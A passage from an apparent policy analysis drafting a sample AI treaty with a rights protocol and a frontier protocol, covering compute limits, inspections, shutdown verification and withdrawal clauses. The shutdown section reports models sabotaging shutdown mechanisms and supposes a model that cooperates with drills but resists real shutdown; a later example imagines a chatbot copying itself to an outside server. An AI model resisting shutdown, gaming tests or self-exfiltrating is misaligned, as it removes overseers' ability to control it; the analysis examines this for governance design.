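Scher and colleagues' remedy is to ban some research. Their inspectors would allow only approved training techniques in medium-sized runs, interview researchers and keep track of where they work. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to follow. The ban might slow progress on algorithms, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Enforcing it would also mean monitoring scientists' careers under a framework whose other protocol restricts surveillance. The sample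 convention should not restrict research, and should instead have evaluators test a sample of models trained below the limit. If those models improve faster than expected, the parties can lower the limit at their next meeting.

### Checking that people can shut a system down

The ban on deploying systems that people cannot reliably shut down has little to do with how much compute went into them. Inspectors would have to check several things:

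- **Copies.** The operator must know where every copy of the model runs and be able to stop them all. An unrecorded copy on a rented server makes the switch useless.
- **Security.** Nobody should be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the operator can't shut down a thief's copy.
- **Behaviour.** The model should not resist. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of trials in one setting, in order to finish a simple task.
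- **Dependence.** A hospital or power grid that relies on the system needs a way to manage without it, or its operators will hesitate to press the button.

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors inside companies could test whether kill switches work quickly. They should do this without warning, on the systems that customers use. But even 300 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the police searches. A capable model might also recognise a drill and cooperate, then resist when a real shutdown would stop it from doing something. Evaluators would need to examine its behaviour in many disguised tests, and no current test can rule out such selective resistance.

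Read literally, the ban would also cover every open release of a model's weights, including small models that harm nobody, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. For harmless models, the protocol should apply the shutdown test to each operator. It should treat the release of weights as deployment beyond recall only if the model was trained above the compute limit or has failed the evaluators' tests for dangerous abilities. This wording could be one of the hardest parts to negotiate, because China's leading developers often publish their weights.

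### The frontier protocol's verification clause

The frontier protocol now gains these provisions:

- **Chip register.** Manufacturers report every advanced AI chip they sell. Parties register each site with at least a tenth of the chips that a 100-day run at the limit would need, at first about 1,200 H100s or their equivalent. They update the register every 90 days and give notice before moving chips.
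- **Resident inspectors.** Any site with enough chips for such a run has inspectors from at least two countries, plus cameras, seals, and power and network monitors. Military sites may use more automated checks, but none is exempt.
- **Training runs.** Developers submit their code, data and planned compute before a run that needs approval. Inspectors repeat random parts of it. Chip time that an operator can't explain counts as training.
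- **Challenge inspections.** Any party may request one. The host must give access within 24 hours unless three-quarters of the other parties vote against the visit. Inspectors also make random visits, so that being chosen implies no suspicion.
- **Models and shutdown.** Evaluators test models before any deployment, including use inside the company, and hold unannounced shutdown drills.
- **Whistleblowers.** Parties protect employees who report a hidden site or run, and offer them asylum if necessary.
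- **Breaches.** A party that lacks staff or equipment gets help and a deadline, as under the Montreal Protocol. An unapproved run stops at once, and inspectors secure the model's weights. A party that refuses access loses its imports of chips and its benefits from the fund until it complies.

The last provision would work against most countries, but less well against the United States or China. Neither depends on the fund, and other parties could not quickly cut off either country's chip supply. Each would comply mainly for the reason it joined, which is to restrain the other.

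### What the two protocols can share

The frontier protocol needs engineers in data centres, while the rights protocol needs people who can read police records and interview victims. Inspectors for one would be of little use for the other, but the two protocols can share some of the work around inspections.

| Function | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Shared | It arranges meetings, translates documents and keeps the lists of parties, but holds no inspection files |
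| Scientific panel | Shared | It can work from public information |
| Incident reports | Shared in summary | One incident can concern both protocols, so every party to the framework gets a short report |
| Contact points and the first stage of whistleblower reports | Shared | A witness should not have to know which protocol applies |
| Inspectors and compliance committees | Separate | They need different skills and answer to different parties |
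| Approval and testing of frontier models | Frontier protocol only | Other states have not accepted the limits |
| Classified inspection data | Separate, with no common database | A leak could expose weapons systems, trade secrets or victims |

Keeping the two protocols' data separate matters most. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China so that each could check the other's compliance. That makes sense for chip registers. But if the same body also kept the rights inspectors' files, the two governments' intelligence services would receive the names of people who had complained about surveillance. Few witnesses would then come forward, and few security services would open their search logs. Likewise, a state that joined only the rights protocol does not need to know the layout of a military data centre.

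Incident reports should also be shared selectively. If a company finds that its chatbot has manipulated children and also copied itself to an outside server, the framework's summary can record that both happened. The rights committee should receive the evidence about the children. The details of how the model copied itself might help someone else repeat it, so only the frontier inspectors should receive them.

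## Withdrawing from one protocol or from the whole framework

A government that objects to an inspection or a finding can also leave the treaty, usually by sending a short letter to the UN Secretary-General and waiting out a notice period. Because the sample convention consists of three linked treaties, its drafter has to decide whether leaving one also means leaving the others.

### The withdrawal clauses

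If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, general treaty law lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that most commentators think states also cannot leave the Covenant's protocol against the death penalty. General treaty law also requires a state to withdraw from a treaty as a whole unless the text allows otherwise.

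All three existing regimes have express withdrawal clauses. The weapons convention's is Article 9 of the United Nations text, the ozone convention's is UNEP's *Article 19*, and the climate convention's is Article 25 of the UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

| Regime | When a party may first give notice | Notice | Leaving one protocol | Leaving the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
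| Weapons | At any time | One year, or longer during a war | Party stays in the framework | Ends membership of every protocol |
| Ozone | After four years | One year | Party stays in the framework | Ends membership of every protocol |
| Climate | After three years | One year | Party stays in the framework | Ends membership of every protocol |

The weapons convention keeps a party bound if it is at war when its one-year notice period ends, so a government can't drop the rules during the fighting. But the duty to accept at least two protocols applies only on joining, so a party could later leave all of them and remain in the convention.

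### Canada's exit from Kyoto

Canada had agreed under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose sharply, according to AFP's *Canada withdrawal from Kyoto is 'bad news'* (2011). The environment minister, Peter Kent, said the protocol would not work because it did not commit the United States and China to reductions (IISD, 2011). Canada notified the UN on 15 December 2011, and its exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the protocol's first period.

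The timing mattered because nobody could judge whether Canada had met its target until that period ended. In February 2012 the advisory branch of Kyoto's compliance committee decided to write to Canada about its likely breach. Canada replied that further discussion had little value because it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance. The branch dropped the matter. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) describes how the enforcement branch later failed to agree on whether it could consider the case. Canada stayed in the climate convention and kept filing its emissions inventories, but left out the extra information Kyoto required.

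A treaty can prevent this. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that leaves must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a party. During the Paris negotiations, AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, proposed in *Article 25 Withdrawal* that an exit should take effect only once the party had fulfilled its current commitment, but governments kept the one-year rule.

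### The American exits

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit on 1 June 2017, but parties could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and it had been in force for only seven months. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back 107 days later. Trump could have left both the agreement and the climate convention in about a year by giving notice under the convention, which the United States had joined long before. A long waiting period in a protocol therefore does little to delay withdrawal if parties can leave sooner through the framework.

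The United States gave notice of its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025 and left on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It then began leaving the climate convention itself, which E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) called unprecedented. That notice is dated 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then, the United States remains a party and is bound by all its duties, although it failed to submit a mandatory emissions report in 2025.

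After February the United States can attend meetings as an observer but can't vote. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* explains that a future president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. That takes 90 days, and joining the agreement takes another 30. The article argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so no new vote would be needed.

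### How the climate convention outlived Kyoto

The United States never joined Kyoto and Canada left it, but both remained parties to the climate convention and could help negotiate a replacement. In 2010 the convention's parties adopted a non-binding text that covered both developed and developing countries. In Durban in December 2011, days before Canada gave notice, they agreed to negotiate a deal for all major emitters by 2015. Kent called this "a way forward" when he announced Canada's exit. The negotiations produced the Paris Agreement.

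The framework saved governments from building a new forum, but it did not save them much time. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) says the new talks began once it was clear that the United States would not ratify Kyoto. That was in 2001, so the replacement took 14 years. It was also weaker, because countries set their own targets. If a frontier protocol failed, its parties could use the framework to try again, but a similar delay would probably make the second attempt useless.

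### Finke's study of exit from AI limits

Proposals to limit frontier AI usually cover the limits in much more detail than how they would end. In July 2026, Finke studied how a cap on training compute would end if China and the members of NATO had agreed to it but some country outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI.

The study surveys the ozone treaties, the Paris Agreement and six arms treaties: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaties on the non-proliferation and the prohibition of nuclear weapons. None defines when its purpose would be achieved and its limits could end. They deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Helfer notes that the departing government generally decides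 for itself whether such events have occurred. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. In order of importance, they are whether the condition accurately tracks the danger, whether it leaves governments enough control, whether parties can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

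| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | National control | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
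| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but nobody can yet say how much would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation works out the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

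The agreement expires unless governments act, which is a weakness because a government that wants no limits only has to block the others. By contrast, the frontier protocol's automatic cuts take effect without further government action. The protocol could borrow the idea of an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the limits, but it should keep the limits in force until the parties accept those conditions.

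Finke would also let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A country outside the agreement that obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit could build a data centre in as little as four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. If no such outsider existed, Finke would have no withdrawal clause, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty's relative success. That treaty is doubtful support because it did let a party end it by giving notice. Japan did so in 1934, and the treaty lapsed for everyone two years later.

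Although a short notice period protects parties from an outsider, it does little to protect them from each other. If a developer started a 100-day training run the day the notice period expired, it would have its model about seven months after giving four months' notice, or about fifteen months after giving a year's notice. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, and a compute limit between rivals would certainly have enforcement problems.

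### A threat that links the two protocols

Suppose one of the two countries listed in the frontier protocol's annex has also joined the rights protocol. The rights committee finds that the country's security service tracked protesters with unapproved facial recognition searches. The government calls the finding interference in its internal affairs and says it will leave the framework unless the committee withdraws the finding.

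Under the usual rule, the country would drop out of the frontier protocol a year later, and its main rival would be unlikely to keep to the limits alone. A dispute about police cameras could therefore end the limits on training. In the earlier example with 100 states, 20 of the frontier protocol's 35 parties had not joined the rights protocol. Those 20 would have good reason to press the rights committee to back down.

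*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* notes that organisations often accommodate a state that threatens to leave. The United States quit the International Labour Organization in 1977, partly because it considered the body politicised, and returned in 1980 after getting some of the changes it wanted.

But governments sometimes leave only the protocol they object to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexicans, most of them on death row. An optional protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations allowed the court to hear the case. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the United States gave notice on 7 March 2005 that it was withdrawing from the protocol, but it stayed in the convention. This let it reject the court's authority without giving up the convention's protection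 for Americans arrested abroad.

### What each remedy would cost

The consular case supports separate exit. If the angry government can leave only the rights protocol, it does not have to give up limits that also restrain its rival. But separate exit weakens the rights protocol, which is partly meant to stop later governments from bringing back surveillance. Leaving out the exit clause, as in the death-penalty protocol, would serve that purpose better. Under the usual rule, however, a government that wanted to leave the rights protocol could then do so only by leaving the whole framework, including the frontier protocol.

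A longer notice period for withdrawing from the frontier protocol would give the other parties time to negotiate or prepare. It would achieve nothing if a party could leave sooner by withdrawing from the whole framework, as the United States could have done in 2017. The longer period would also bind parties to the limit while a country outside the protocol catches up, which might discourage the major powers from joining.

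A **survival clause** keeps the frontier protocol in force for a state that leaves the framework. Treaty law permits this if the text provides for it. The departing state would still have to pay its share of the secretariat's costs, and the protocol would have to repeat the framework's duty to report incidents. A determined government could send a second withdrawal letter to leave the frontier protocol too, but it would then have to abandon the training limits openly, as a separate decision.

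Some investment treaties go further and protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after a state leaves. A similar clause would be a mistake in an AI treaty. Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties and found that governments were more likely to end one unilaterally when it protected investments for longer after termination. This is a correlation, but few governments would accept training limits that still bound them for a decade after they withdrew.

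The drafter could also open the protocols to states outside the framework. The United States never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child but has belonged to two of its optional protocols since 2002. The weapons convention also lets a state outside it accept and apply a protocol by notifying the UN. A state could then leave the framework and rejoin the frontier protocol, but the protocol might not bind it in the meantime, and nothing would oblige it to rejoin. States that wanted only one protocol would also have less reason to join the framework, which would then receive fewer incident reports. The survival clause gives most of the same benefit without this drawback.

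### The exit clause

The draft therefore combines separate exit, a longer notice period and a survival clause:

- **Framework, Article 8 (withdrawal).** A party may leave the framework or either protocol at any time with one year's notice. Leaving the framework also ends membership of the rights protocol, but not of the frontier protocol. This is the only exception to the rule that a protocol's parties must belong to the framework.
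- **Rights protocol.** The committee finishes any case about events before the exit took effect and publishes its findings. The departing state must preserve the evidence. Inspectors could not force their way in afterwards, but leaving would not make the case disappear, as it did for Canada.
- **Frontier protocol, notice.** Inspectors stay until the year is over. If one party gives notice, any other party may do so within 60 days and leave on the same date, so that nobody has to keep to the limits longer than its rival. A party that cancels its notice must start again from the beginning. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1993 with one day left, and claimed ten years later that it needed to wait only one more day.
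- **Frontier protocol, outsiders.** If a non-party is close to training above the limit, the parties meet within 14 days and can raise the limit 60 days later. This takes 74 days, less than Finke's four months. If the listed states can't agree to raise it, a party may leave with four months' notice, provided that a majority of the parties confirms the danger.
- **Frontier protocol, departure of a listed state.** The prohibitions are suspended for any remaining party that asks, but the chip register, inspections and approval body continue. Without such a rule, lawyers could argue that the protocol had ended altogether, because its prohibitions needed that state's ratification to begin.

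## Choosing between one framework and separate treaties in late 2026

The drafter can now compare the complete sample convention with two simpler designs. Governments could negotiate two unconnected treaties, one for each set of prohibitions, or a single treaty that binds every party to both sets.

### The assembled draft

| | Framework | Rights protocol | Frontier protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Aims, general duties, incident reports, a conference, a secretariat and a scientific panel | Bans on social scoring by public authorities, indiscriminate biometric surveillance and manipulation of vulnerable people | Bans on unapproved training above the compute limit and on deploying systems that people cannot reliably shut down |
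| Membership | Any state or regional organisation, with no duty to accept a protocol | Parties to the framework that have a working national inspection body | Parties to the framework, with special terms for Taiwan |
| Entry into force | 90 days after ten ratifications | Ten ratifications | Reporting and the approval body after ten ratifications; the bans once the listed states (the United States and China) have ratified |
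| Updating | New protocols by consensus, or by two-thirds after two failed attempts | Amendments that bind only the states that ratify them | Adjustments that bind all parties after 60 days, and automatic yearly cuts to the limit |
| Verification | Parties' own reports | Registers, search logs, complaints, national inspectors and international visits | Chip register, resident inspectors, challenge inspections, tests of models and shutdown drills |
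| Exit | One year's notice; also ends membership of the rights protocol, but not of the frontier protocol | One year's notice; open cases continue | One year's notice; other parties may leave on the same date |

Comparing the clauses side by side shows that the frontier protocol doesn't say when the automatic cuts to the compute limit begin. Suppose negotiators agree on 10²⁶ operations, and the United States and China take four years to ratify. If the limit falls by two-thirds a year from the day the protocol opens, it will be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ when the two countries join. If the cuts wait until both have ratified, efficiency gains at the central estimate will have made the original limit 64 times looser in effect. The bans should therefore start six months after the last listed state ratifies, and the parties should use those months to set the opening level under the adjustment rule. Each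 listed state could veto a figure it disliked, although a deadlock would delay the bans further.

The rights protocol may also start later than expected, despite its low threshold. A state can't join until it has an independent body that can inspect its security services, and many governments would need a new law to create one. Even the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has no bans or inspectors, has gained only one ratification in more than two years.

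The framework would also duplicate some existing UN work. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, nearly 4,000 people took part in the dialogue, which will meet again in New York in 2027. The framework should use this panel instead of creating another. It would still add a legal duty to report incidents and the power to adopt protocols, which the UN's dialogue and panel both lack.

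### How many states each design would bind

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 states would accept only the rights bans, 20 only the frontier bans, 15 both and 15 neither. If no state accepts a ban it dislikes, the three designs compare as follows.

| Design | States with any duty | Bound by the rights bans | Bound by the frontier bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with two protocols | Up to 100 | 65 | 35 |
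| Two unconnected treaties | 85 | 65 | 35 |
| One treaty with both sets of bans | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The single treaty does badly unless many governments would accept a ban they don't want in order to join. The bans have the same number of parties under the framework as under separate treaties. At the start, the framework's only membership advantage is that up to 15 more states would have to report serious incidents. The choice between those two designs therefore depends mostly on whether a shared forum would help or hinder the protocols over time.

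### The case for a shared framework

A framework, unlike what Villalobos and Maas call piecemeal treaties, leaves room to add protocols when new dangers appear. If companies started selling AI agents that could run a large fraud without human help, the framework's conference could propose a protocol at its next meeting. Without a framework, somebody would first have to persuade governments to open talks, pay for them and agree on rules of procedure.

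Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt a framework quickly because the UN's work and the AI safety summits do not appear on track to detect or prevent unacceptably dangerous systems.

A shared forum also helps small countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare one central AI institution with several separate ones. A central institution can have more political weight and avoid duplicate work, and a foreign ministry with two AI specialists can follow one set of meetings but not six. It can also discourage forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to decide in its favour.

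### The case against

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warn that central institutions can be slow and brittle, and they give trade talks as an example. Nineteen countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, whereas the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later round also covered services and patents, so the number of parties was not the only cause of delay.

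Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a conflict between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep states out and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Separate protocols partly solve this, since the framework can be broad while each protocol is strict. But they recommend centralisation only for "a set of coherent issues", and it is not obvious that police cameras and training runs form one. They also warn that a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

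Vague duties are another common complaint. Mina Narayanan, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the Council of Europe's convention "light on details", according to GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*. Matz-Lück warns that states deadlocked before they sign a framework are often still deadlocked afterwards, so the details may never be added.

Radoslav Dimitrov argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments sometimes design institutions to hide a failed negotiation or relieve pressure to act, rather than to solve a problem. One of his cases is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments created in 2000 after failing to agree on a forest treaty. The forum can hold discussions but cannot impose binding rules.

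The sample framework could end up the same way. If 60 states joined it but neither protocol took effect, ministers would still meet, receive incident reports and cite the convention as evidence that they were acting on AI. The draft can reduce this risk with an expiry clause. If neither protocol has taken effect within five years of the framework taking effect, the framework should end unless two-thirds of its parties vote to keep it. The clause would not make the protocols easier to agree, but it would stop the framework from continuing by default without them.

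*Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, argues for AI initiatives within existing UN agencies because a broad AI organisation would struggle to manage members' competing priorities and political values. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* similarly favours targeted regimes for separate problems, because a narrower subject may make agreement easier. Its example is AI in armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. But governments had discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade and still couldn't agree to negotiate a binding text at the weapons convention's review conference in November. This suggests that narrowing the subject helps little when a major power rejects the rule itself.

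A quarrel about who could speak at the review conference stopped the review of all the convention's protocols, which supports the worry that disputes spread. For this reason, the sample convention gives each protocol its own meetings, agenda and budget. But each safeguard leaves the two protocols with less in common, which weakens the argument for putting them under one framework.

### Evidence on whether treaties work

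In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a review of 224 studies that combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. In those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature a drafter can choose that was associated with better results.

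The association may exaggerate the effect of enforcement, because governments might accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. The underlying data can also mislead, as Christopher Fariss argued in 2018. Human-rights monitors have become stricter, he wrote, so a country's record can appear to worsen after it joins a treaty when only the standard has changed. After correcting for this, he found that countries that ratified human-rights treaties tended to respect those rights more.

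The review's finding applies differently to each part of the sample convention. The framework has no enforcement. The rights protocol has stronger inspections than those in most human-rights treaties, but its only penalty is bad publicity. The frontier protocol can cut off a party's supply of chips, which makes it somewhat like a trade treaty, although this penalty would work least well against the two countries the protocol most needs. Unconnected treaties could contain the same penalties, so the finding supports strong protocols whether or not they share a framework.

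### Governments that want international rules

Singapore has come closest to proposing the sample convention. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common legal framework at the same session.

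Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, their misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. But he said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. This suggests that Singapore might accept the frontier protocol's ban on systems that people can't shut down but hesitate over its training limit. The rights protocol would be harder for Singapore to accept, because its police plan to have more than 200,000 cameras by the mid-2030s and might not want foreign inspectors to check how they use them.

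Five days earlier, Finland and Norway had published a declaration on frontier AI. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The declaration is often described as stronger than it is. Garekar, for example, writes that it calls for binding international oversight, but the text doesn't use the word "binding". This version lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, one fewer than the count reported elsewhere, and remains open to others.

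On 9 November, nine governments signed a similar declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is close to the frontier protocol's shutdown rule, though the quoted words exclude stolen copies and models others have downloaded. Google and the Chinese developers did not sign.

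Five governments signed both declarations, so 24 countries have signed at least one. If half of them ratified the frontier protocol, that would be more than the ten ratifications needed to start its reporting duties. But these countries would bring very little frontier development under the protocol. By the 2025 estimate used earlier, countries other than the United States and China together hosted only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

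Many of the rights protocol's first parties could come from the same countries. At least 15 of the 24, including Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention or are covered by the EU's signature. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed one or both frontier declarations, but they seem less likely to open their security services to inspectors.

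Neither declaration mentions human rights. The two causes do overlap at the United Nations. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recall that the UN human rights office recommended in 2021 that states expressly ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and they see growing agreement on approaches based on human rights. The texts governments signed on frontier AI this autumn don't reflect that agreement, so a drafter can't assume that supporters of frontier limits want the rights bans in the same package.

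### The United States and China

The American government is the biggest obstacle to a shared framework. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

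His position on frontier risk is less fixed than that sentence suggests. Earlier in November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The frontier protocol's simultaneous start is meant to meet this condition. The United States might therefore one day accept frontier limits that also bind China, though probably not under this president. It will probably not join the rights protocol soon.

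China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that AI should always remain under human control, and it opposed exclusive groups of countries and supply-chain barriers. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. If that organisation produced its own framework convention, governments could have two competing frameworks. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two powers have been moving further apart.

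China could plausibly join the frontier protocol if the United States did too, particularly in return for access to chips. This is an inference from China's general statements, since it has not offered to cap its own training runs. One reason for doubt is Balakrishnan's statement that China associates missing the industrial revolution with a century of humiliation and has no intention of missing out again. China is very unlikely to accept the rights protocol's requirement that it let inspectors examine police surveillance.

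Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. A simple calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose both governments are keeping to the limit. If one breaks it, it gains an advantage worth *A* but raises the chance of a catastrophe by *d*, and the catastrophe would cost it *L*. It does better to keep to the limit if

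*d* × *L* > *A*

The result depends heavily on how dangerous a government believes frontier AI to be. If a leader thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the advantage is good, a 2% increase in its probability is enough to favour restraint. A leader who puts the increase at 0.1% would break the limit. If the rival is already racing, much of the danger exists anyway, so holding back prevents less of it and sacrifices more. Both governments could therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither would hold back first.

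### The EU and developing countries

The EU is the large party most likely to join both protocols. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned social scoring, some manipulative systems, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The European Commission's president also signed the declaration led by Finland and Norway. But the EU couldn't join the rights protocol effectively without its member states, because the EU treaties leave national security to them and the AI Act exempts it. Inspectors could enter a French security service, for example, only if France had also joined.

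The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks together with China, has pressed mainly for access to technology. In 2024 more than 140 countries, many of them in the group, sponsored a China-led General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The same concern came up at the UN dialogue in July, where co-chair Ambassador López of El Salvador, a Group of 77 member, said that taking part effectively requires skills, infrastructure and financing, as well as a place in the room.

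At the same meeting, Secretary-General Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and, separately, for red lines to protect human rights. He also promised to propose a Global Fund for AI that would provide skills, data and affordable computing power. If that fund gives computing time to every developing country, the frontier protocol's fund will be a weaker incentive for them to accept limits. The protocol's fund would have to offer something extra, such as access to approved frontier models.

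No government has said whether it would join either protocol, so every entry in this table is an inference.

| Government | Rights protocol | Frontier protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Doubtful | Plausible for the shutdown rule, doubtful for the training limit |
| Finland and Norway | Likely | Likely |
| Gulf signatories of the declarations | Unlikely | Plausible, if they keep access to chips |
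| United States | Unlikely | Only together with China, and probably not under President Trump |
| China | Very unlikely | Only together with the United States |
| EU | Likely, alongside its member states | Likely |
| Group of 77 members | Mixed | Plausible for many, if joining brings models and computing time |

### Which design would bind states soonest

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. If urgency matters most, a drafter should care more about how soon any rule would bind anyone than about having a complete system.

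Separate treaties have the advantage here because neither has to wait for the other or for a framework. The EU and a few like-minded countries could draft a rights treaty from bans that much of Europe already has. Having to set up inspection bodies would slow ratification, but no more than it would under the sample convention.

The major powers could conclude a separate frontier treaty very quickly if they wanted one. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Moscow on a partial ban on nuclear tests. They finished the text in ten days, and the treaty took effect that October. Over 100 countries signed it. The speed is partly misleading, because the talks followed years of failed negotiations on a complete ban. The treaty also needed no inspectors, because the three powers could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from a distance. A limit on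 AI training would take much longer to negotiate, but starting with talks among the major powers could still work.

The framework would probably be slower than separate treaties but could require more countries to report incidents. If negotiations began in 2027 and took two years, the framework would be unlikely to take effect before 2030. The single treaty would be slowest, because governments would have to settle every dispute about both police surveillance and training runs before they could restrict either.

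The sample convention can close part of the gap by starting its shutdown ban earlier. Both frontier bans now wait for the United States and China, although any other party may apply them sooner. The shutdown ban could instead begin for all parties after ten ratifications. Unlike the training limit, it is useful among countries without frontier developers, because they can refuse to let anyone deploy an unsafe system on their territory. An American company that wanted to sell there would have to pass the test. The companies that signed in Paris have already accepted something similar, so this should be the easiest frontier rule to adopt.

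### Which design would cover the states that matter

None of the designs would bring the heaviest users of mass surveillance under the rights bans. Separate treaties and the framework would both bind the countries willing to accept those bans. A single treaty with both sets of rules would lose many of these countries, because some governments that accept surveillance bans would refuse the frontier limits.

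For frontier AI, the designs differ mainly in what they would require of the United States and China. A single treaty would require both to accept inspections of their police and security services as well as their data centres. The sample convention would not require these inspections, but both countries would still have to join a framework with human rights among its aims and a UN panel that Washington voted against. With two separate treaties, they could accept the frontier limits alone, so this design has the best chance of covering both countries, even if that chance is small in late 2026.

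The draft can get nearly the same result by adding another exception, which should let listed states join the frontier protocol directly if they accept its duty to report incidents. Under the existing exit clause, the United States could join the framework, leave it a year later and remain in the frontier protocol, so it makes little sense to require it to join the framework first. Other outsiders are kept out because direct entry would give them less reason to join the framework, but that concern matters much less for the two states without which the frontier bans can't start.

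The framework should also leave room for a bilateral deal. If the United States and China agreed on limits by themselves, the conference could offer their text to other states as the frontier protocol instead of opening rival negotiations. Other countries would lose influence over the text, and many would resent that. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty between themselves, and nearly every state eventually joined.

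### Which design would break most easily

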